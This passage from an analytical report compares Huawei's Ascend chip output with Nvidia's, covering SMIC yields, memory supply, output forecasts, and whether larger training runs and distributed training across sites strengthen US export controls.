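Cottier and Bye searched for other large AI sites in China and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. One belongs to the data-centre company VNET, and the other is Huawei's site at Wuhu.

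A press report described in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) is hard to reconcile with this. According to the report, Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, has finished a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. At CloudMatrix's power use per chip, drawing a full gigawatt would take roughly half a million Ascends or more, at least a third of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The gigawatt is therefore more likely to be the power the site could eventually support than the power its chips draw now.

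DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, a cluster on Horinger's scale, according to people quoted in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Those chips would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

A shortage of chips, rather than of buildings or electricity, seems to keep Chinese sites small. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 GW of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States, though they note that published estimates for China differ 15-fold. At 1.5 kW each, 1.5 million Ascends would need a little over 2 GW. Many older buildings, like the North zone at Horinger, lack the cooling for AI servers, but China can build new ones more easily than it can make more chips.

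### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the processor dies for the newest Ascends. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. SMIC instead prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower, more expensive and more error-prone. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

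Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes the dies, then:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Applying the formula to a standard 300 mm wafer gives:

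| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 19 | 62 |
| Chips per wafer | 9 | 31 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 7 | 16 |

A 950 has only about half an H100's computing power, less than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would provide twice as much as a wafer of 910Cs. The calculation leaves out dies lost at the wafer's edge, failures in packaging, and the possibility of selling a die with a few faulty cores switched off. SMIC's real yields aren't public, so the calculation reliably shows that 950s would provide more computing power per wafer, but not how much more.

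In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, McGuire says the drop in performance may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips and that TSMC made most of the 910Cs. The yield calculation supports the first claim, because a company with TSMC's yields would have much less reason to make its flagship chip weaker.

SMIC may still be able to make enough dies despite low yields. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At the yields in the table, all the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year would take fewer than 3,000 wafers a month. Even if the true yields were a third as high, 15% of SMIC's advanced capacity would be enough.

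(Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would give Huawei millions of Ascend dies per month. But 20,000 wafers have room for only about 2.1 million dies of the 910C's size, working or not, so the figure makes more sense per year.)

### Living off the stockpile

Huawei built many of its earlier Ascends from foreign parts. According to Patel and colleagues, it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. It also had access to about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between when the US announced its memory controls in December 2024 and when they took full effect.

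A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Huawei could already make more dies than it had memory for. They also noted that Chinese negotiators had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but not on lithography tools or access to TSMC. This is good evidence that the Chinese government also saw memory as the bottleneck.

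Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, though smuggled HBM can replace some of it. Patel and colleagues describe shipments of non-functional chips that carried working HBM. Epoch AI uses unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue to estimate the quantity smuggled, but calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

Huawei's other solution was to design a chip that doesn't need HBM. The 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT but probably uses slower, more plentiful memory, similar to that in phones. It reads data at 1.6 TB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's text before answering. Slow memory does less harm at that stage.

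### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory can support. The last column below shows those chip counts converted at Epoch AI's rates.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
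| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's total computing power would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would not be enough to fill Colossus 2.

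The total overstates what Huawei can offer for training. Half of the units are 950PRs, which Huawei did not design for training. The other 750,000 or so chips are equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, and companies will use many of them to run finished models.

Huawei's behaviour suggests that it can't meet demand for its AI chips. In September 2026 it put off selling them worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It also admitted at its annual conference that supply was falling short (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

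### With Chinese memory alone

A stockpile can be used only once, so Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. For 2026, that is the 240,000 950DTs in the third row, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power. By 2028 it could be around 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The 4% figure includes memory from every source, so treating it and these lower figures as a single forecast for successive years would exaggerate Huawei's decline.

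The estimate depends mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month in 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes that a finished chip comes five months after the wafer and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much.

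HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because a manufacturer has to stack several thin dies and connect them vertically, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers had a 95% chance of working, only about 66% of the stacks would work.

Even the 2026 figure may be too high. In late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips would need nearly a million stacks, so either an undisclosed supplier is producing a substantial amount or some of the chips will arrive later than expected. Losing all 240,000 would lower Huawei's share of Nvidia's output only from 3.8% to 3.3%, but it would be a serious problem for DeepSeek, whose planned cluster would take half of the 950DTs that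 Epoch AI expects in 2026.

### From scarce memory to weak chips

If memory limits how many chips a company can make, then:

total computing = usable HBM in gigabytes × computing per gigabyte

Epoch AI uses this to split Nvidia's lead over a Huawei that has only Chinese HBM. The figures show how many times more Nvidia has:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
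| Total computing | about 200 | about 100 |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

On a logarithmic scale, memory supply accounts for about 80% of the computing gap in 2026 and about half in 2028. Chinese factories should have made up much of the memory shortfall by 2028, but Nvidia will be selling mostly Rubin Ultras by then, which do far more computing with each gigabyte. More memory alone would therefore help less than it would in 2026.

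The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth because Nvidia's chips have improved more slowly in bandwidth than in arithmetic. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, the chips it produced in 2026 would have 1.4% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, rising to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is a better measure of capacity for serving models than for pretraining them.

Huawei could equip more chips from the same memory supply by putting less memory on each one. Nvidia may do the same with Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB per Rubin Ultra chip instead of the 1 TB in early reports, which is one reason its estimate of Nvidia's computing per gigabyte is so high. But with less memory per chip, Huawei would need more dies from SMIC for the same amount of memory, and SMIC's yields would matter much more.

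### Why the estimates differ

Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 250,000 chips to 2 million:

| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese HBM only in 2026 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | not modelled |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | not modelled |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | all sources |
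| Epoch AI | not given | 240,000 | Chinese HBM only |

The estimates are much closer when they cover the same memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 as foreign HBM ran out, and their figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for production using only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's total is much higher mainly because it includes 750,000 950PRs, which need no HBM, and assumes the stockpile lasts another year. Patel and colleagues mentioned slower memory as an option but considered it unsuitable for leading models.

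McGuire instead starts from public estimates of Huawei's production and assumes rapid growth, without asking where the memory would come from. (He credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues at that firm give 805,000 for 2025, and a number like his for 2026.) Even in his high case, with 4 million chips in 2027, Huawei would have only 2% of Nvidia's computing power that year, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

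More optimistic views rest on the size of Chinese industry. Shilov (2026) reports in *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* that CXMT's total capacity for ordinary memory was close to that of the American company Micron in 2026. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its wafers, once it has the tools to convert its production lines. Huawei is also building its own chip factories. Patel and colleagues calculate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, which is 17% of Nvidia's output. These are reasons to expect fast growth later, but CXMT needs time to convert its lines, and ordinary memory is selling very well in the meantime.

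Some analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90% of China's market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. This is consistent with the low production estimates, because if Nvidia sells little in China, domestic companies can have nearly the whole market and still make too few chips to meet demand.

China's supply also includes chips that Huawei didn't make, so a Chinese developer with access to them has more computing power available than Huawei's output suggests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Smuggled chips probably amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, although the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

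### How far Huawei could get by 2030

Chinese memory production should keep growing after 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is still only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

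Smuggling on a very large scale wouldn't close the gap either. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output that year.

Huawei is also trying to speed up the chips themselves. In September 2026 it raised its promised improvement over two generations from fourfold to sevenfold, partly by designing the chips for shorter number formats. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia through 2030, because SMIC's transistors will improve too slowly. Huawei's gains have to come mostly from larger packages and better designs, which Nvidia can also use.

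Its main hope after that is LogicFolding, a method of stacking processor dies. Huawei says a first version made its 2026 phone chip 54% denser and cut power use by 41%. Most of the equipment for joining two layers is free of export controls, and Chinese companies are good at packaging. But stacking makes the yield problem worse, because both dies have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Testing the dies before joining them would avoid some of that waste. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies in its Feynman chips.

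## Does larger-scale training strengthen or weaken chip restrictions?

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. Whether larger training runs make these disadvantages more damaging depends on how the two combine and how much a competitor can make up for them with better networks and software.

### How the disadvantages multiply

The argument that larger training strengthens chip restrictions has five steps:

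1. Leading training runs need more computing every year.
2. A restricted competitor has weaker chips, so it needs more of them for the same run.
3. More chips need more links and power, and they cause more failures.
4. The same restrictions limit how many chips the competitor can make.
5. The disadvantages therefore multiply.

The first step has held so far. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times the compute used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

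Epoch AI's forecasts for 2026 quantify the second and fourth steps. It expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and 5.9 million from Nvidia, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

units: 5.9 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.9

computing per unit: (23 ÷ 5.9) ÷ (0.88 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 6.6

total gap: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

These are peak figures. Cunningham's comparison of the two companies' chips in training implies a further factor of 1.6 to 2 for Huawei's lower utilisation. If every chip went into training, the gap would be roughly 42 to 52. (Many of them will run finished models, where Huawei's chips do better.)

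Export controls explain only part of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. They restrict the memory Huawei needs to make more chips and the manufacturing process it needs to make better ones. But AMD faces no such limits and still sells far less than Nvidia, so Huawei would probably trail Nvidia without controls too. Chip volume and performance also affect each other, since Huawei accepted a weaker design for the Ascend 950 so it could make more of them.

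The gap of 26 is the same whether the largest run takes 10,000 chips or a million, so the multiplication alone doesn't show that growth makes restrictions more harmful. Growth could make them more harmful if the largest runs became too big for the competitor to attempt, or if each chip contributed less in a bigger cluster.

### Does the penalty for size grow with size?

Failures are the clearest reason to expect each chip to contribute less in a bigger cluster. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated jobs on up to 2.4 million chips. In the more usual set-up, a job drops the block of chips containing a fault and continues with the rest, but the whole cluster pauses while the job reconfigures. In the alternative, 16 groups of chips train without waiting for each other. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent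 on useful training.

| Chips | One group | Useful work, in fault-free chips | Sixteen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 132,000 | 99% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 240,000 | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 414,000 | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 696,000 | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 960,000 | 86% |

Suppose the leader trains on 150,000 chips and the competitor's chips are an eighth as fast. If both sides use one group, the competitor needs the equivalent of about 1.06 million fault-free chips to keep up, and even 2.4 million actual chips, sixteen times the leader's number, fall short. If both use sixteen groups, the competitor needs about 1.3 million chips, or 8.6 times the leader's number. The competitor's penalty for needing a larger cluster can therefore grow with the scale of training, but software can remove most of it.

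In the simulation, every chip fails once a year, three to nine times as often as in the Nvidia clusters compared earlier. At Llama 3.1's failure rate, a cluster would need about 870,000 chips to have as many interruptions as the 150,000 chips in the first row. Colossus 2 had about 580,000 in November 2026, and the largest known run on Chinese chips used 50,000. Failures would therefore add little to the competitor's burden at present cluster sizes, unless Ascends are much less reliable than Nvidia's GPUs.

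Batch size, the amount of text processed per update, also limits how many chips can work well together, because beyond a certain point a larger batch barely improves the result. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* draws on research suggesting that this point rises with roughly the square root of the total training text. If a developer makes both the model and the text four times as large, the run needs 16 times the computing, but the useful batch only doubles. If the developer then uses 16 times as many chips, with four times as many per copy of the model, the cluster holds four times as many copies, and each gets half as much text per update. Pipelines then spend more time partly empty. A competitor with weaker chips reaches this problem earlier because it needs more chips for the same run.

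In runs on up to about 30,000 chips, the measured losses from both causes have been small. Meta's engineers estimated much larger losses at 98,000 GPUs, but mostly from slow restarts, which they found a way to avoid.

LongCat's accelerators reached about half as large a share of their peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s did. The gap could be a penalty for cluster size, but it could equally come from the chips or their software. A team in Shenzhen nearly tripled the utilisation of its Ascends by changing only the software and the way it divided the model. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train the same model on Ascend clusters of several sizes, and none of the cases includes such a test. The penalty for size is probably modest at 50,000 chips and could become serious at a million.

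### What better systems can recover

In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, leonliao argues that the single chip is the wrong unit of comparison. The essay responds to an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk that argued China couldn't train frontier models on many weak chips because their networks would be too slow and their software too immature. That is true of chips on an ordinary network, leonliao replies, but Huawei designs the cabinets, optical links, memory and software as one system. The essay's main example is CloudMatrix 384, which has a higher peak 16-bit speed than an NVL72.

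This argument has strong support. US rules restrict chips, memory and chipmaking tools much more tightly than networks, and Huawei can design its own switches and links. Epoch AI also considers Huawei most competitive in large systems. Huawei's disadvantage is also smaller in cost than in speed. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

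Export controls may also help Huawei improve. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia now have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, find faults in the software and report them. leonliao argues that even a system half as efficient as Nvidia's can improve this way, because its customers can't count on getting anything better. Geopolitical Monitor says the controls slow down a Chinese alternative while making it inevitable. It argues that the new H200 policy has done little to change this, because Chinese buyers still can't rely on getting licences.

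But better systems can't close most of the gap, because they mainly raise utilisation. If Huawei matched Nvidia's utilisation, the gap in training would fall from 42–52 times to 26 times. Even if Huawei's chips reached 100% of their peak, which is impossible in practice, and Nvidia's stayed at 40%, the gap would still be about tenfold. CloudMatrix 384 is ahead of the NVL72 because it uses 5.3 times as many chips, which is a good solution for one customer but does nothing about the overall chip shortage. leonliao also concedes that the largest SuperPoDs have not yet been shown to train a frontier model stably and at high utilisation.

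Hsu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in the US, makes a more sweeping version of the systems argument in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*. He describes chip denial as a speed bump. He thinks electricity, data centres, cooling and the ability to put AI to use now limit China more than access to any particular chip. He may be right about spreading finished models through an economy, which is his main concern. But his argument fits training badly, because China has plenty of electricity, and Huawei couldn't make enough AI chips for customers at home, so it put off selling them abroad.

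Relaxing the controls would also have a large effect. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Huawei's expected output for the year.

### Is one large cluster enough?

A country doesn't need to match its rival's total chip output to train a leading model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to keep up, and compares this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require equal arsenals. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. A cluster of 100,000 would take about 2% of China's total. CSIS thought China could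 build a cluster that size and possibly follow American companies to 300,000–500,000 chips and beyond.

(The projection is probably too high. It included 1.9 million H20s and B20s that Nvidia was expected to deliver in 2024 and 2025, and the US government interrupted H20 sales in April 2025.)

The argument works well for models like the best Chinese models of 2026. DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Based on a scaled-up version of Cunningham's estimate for 50,000 of these chips, such a cluster could complete the main training run of a model like Kimi K3 in about 15 days.

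A training run the size of Grok 4's would take DeepSeek's cluster about ten and a half months. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic. If the leaders' runs keep growing fivefold a year, a leading run one year after Grok 4's would take the same cluster more than four years.

The Chinese government could concentrate chips further by giving one developer every Ascend suited to training that Huawei makes in 2026, about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips ran at 17% of peak performance, as LongCat did, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about ten weeks, and one five times as large would take about 11 months. Giving one developer everyone else's chips would gain it about one year on the trend, compared with DeepSeek's planned cluster.

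Getting enough chips for such a cluster would be harder than finding room for it. Epoch AI mentions an unconfirmed plan to expand Horinger to as many as 50 buildings. At the average capacity per building expected for December 2026, they would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as Colossus 2 had in November. That is one and a half times Huawei's entire output for 2026.

Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that dozens of developers were competing for China's domestic chip supply and using a substantial part of it to run models. Experiments also need chips, and Cunningham thinks the main training run may account for only a fifth of a programme's computing. A government could order companies to pool their chips, but they would have to delay their own models and limit their services.

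CSIS itself expects the strategy to fail in the long run. It cites forecasts that a frontier model will need millions of GPUs by 2030, by which time China could no longer assemble a competitive cluster from smuggled, modified and domestic chips. Both sides therefore agree that larger-scale training strengthens the restrictions, but they disagree about when this starts to matter. A competitor content to reach each level of ability a year or two late has more time, because better training methods keep lowering the amount of computing each level requires.

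### Training across distant sites

A competitor without one huge site could link several smaller ones. With enough optical fibre, this needs no special training method. Epoch AI planned a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 American sites, connected by a 4,800 km network. The sites would exchange gradients after every update, which would take about 0.22 seconds of each five-second step. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has already tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

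DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes do with much slower connections:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each of *M* sites trains on its own text for *H* steps without contacting the others, and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. The sites average their changes: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
4. A second optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights. It also carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. All sites then continue from the new weights.

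If *H* is 500, the sites exchange data once every 500 steps. In the earlier example of two rented sites training Llama 3.1 on 758 H100s each, they would exchange 810 GB every nine hours instead of every 65 seconds. That takes an average of only 0.2 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business internet connection can provide.

The decoupled version that Douillard and colleagues simulated also removes the wait at each exchange. A coordinator running on ordinary processors collects one part of the model at a time from whichever sites are ready, combines the copies, counting sites that have processed more text more heavily, and sends back the result. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site receives the current weights when it returns.

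Developers have now tested such methods on fairly large models:

- *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a model with 107 billion parameters over a network of one gigabit per second.
- Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters that independent participants trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens, in return for rewards. Each participant provided at least eight B200s.
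- Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods.
- *Agora* (2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters that 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. It achieved 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster, although participants kept joining and leaving.

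The Covenant team reduced the traffic further by compressing each exchange. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. The participant kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next exchange. Because participants exchanged changes only every 30 steps, total traffic fell more than 4,000-fold.

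The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 70B, but it did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. This is a respectable result, because Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text. But the run used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of LongCat's total and roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's.

Less frequent communication between sites may also waste some computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that spreading a run over eight sites reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the computing power, and extrapolates to a sixfold loss with 10,000 sites. Google's results are better. Its models trained at eight sites averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training, though these were small models, with 9 billion parameters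 or fewer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, cites research in which these methods compared better with ordinary training as models grew. If that continues, training across a handful of large sites should lose little performance.

### Who gains from training across sites

These methods would help a restricted competitor somewhat. It needs more chips for the same run, so it benefits more when a fault no longer stops all of them. It could also train one model on chips that don't work well together in a single cluster. Google has trained a model on two generations of TPU at once without losing quality, even though the slowest group of chips ran 18% slower than the fastest. A Chinese developer might similarly use Ascends at one site and Nvidia GPUs at another. That would be harder because the two use different software and handle numbers differently, and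 Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training one model on several makers' chips.

China also has fibre between its cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a research network that links 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services and doesn't show that anyone has trained a large model this way, so the 98% figure is weak evidence.

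The leaders can use the same methods, and Google developed some of the best. Google has also trained Gemini models across several buildings, and Microsoft has agreed to spend more than $10 billion on fibre between its data centres, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. American companies have many chips but struggle to get enough electricity in one place, so joining sites could lead directly to larger runs. China has too few chips, and connecting sites doesn't give it more. The leaders therefore probably gain at least as much as China does.

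The methods may help the restricted side more with avoiding enforcement. Hsu wants the United States to aim its controls at very large clusters, and the November rule on rented computing already counts linked data centres together. Both approaches work best when a large training run needs one big site or an expensive private network. If two sites can train a model over an ordinary internet connection, authorities and data-centre operators will find the run much harder to notice.

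### The cases compared

In the last column, "strengthens" means the case supports the view that larger training makes chip restrictions more effective. "Weakens" means the case supports the view that good systems make up for weak chips.

| Case | Chips | Links | Main limit | Larger training strengthens or weakens restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | NVLink in each server, slower network between servers | Failures | Strengthens slightly: failures rise with chip count, but good operators lose little time |
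| Colossus 2 | About 580,000 B200s and B300s | Mainly 72-GPU copper racks | Power | Strengthens: competitors need ever more chips to match it |
| Nvidia NVL72 and Kyber | 72 per domain, 144 planned | Copper | Building the rack | Strengthens: large domains are hard to build, and weak chips depend on them more |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 per pod | Copper and optical torus | Traffic between distant chips | Weakens: a large pod makes up for slower chips, if supply is good |
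| AMD Helios | 72 per rack | UALink over Ethernet | Time to develop the rack | Mixed: AMD could buy the switch, but still shipped more than a year after Nvidia |
| US export controls | Limits on each chip and on rented computing | No general limit on network size | Enforcement | Mixed: networks are fairly free, but chips and memory are not |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | Slower NVLink, ordinary InfiniBand | Network between servers | Weakens, but only for limits on links |
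| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 Ascend 910Cs | Optical | Chip supply and power | Weakens for one system, but uses up scarce chips |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | 50,000 accelerators, probably 25,000 Ascend 910Cs | Fast links in superpods, Ethernet between them | Memory and low utilisation | Mixed: the run succeeded, but did the work of only about 8,400 H100s |
| Huawei Horinger | About 113,000 Ascends | Not public | Chip supply | Strengthens: one of China's largest sites has 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity |
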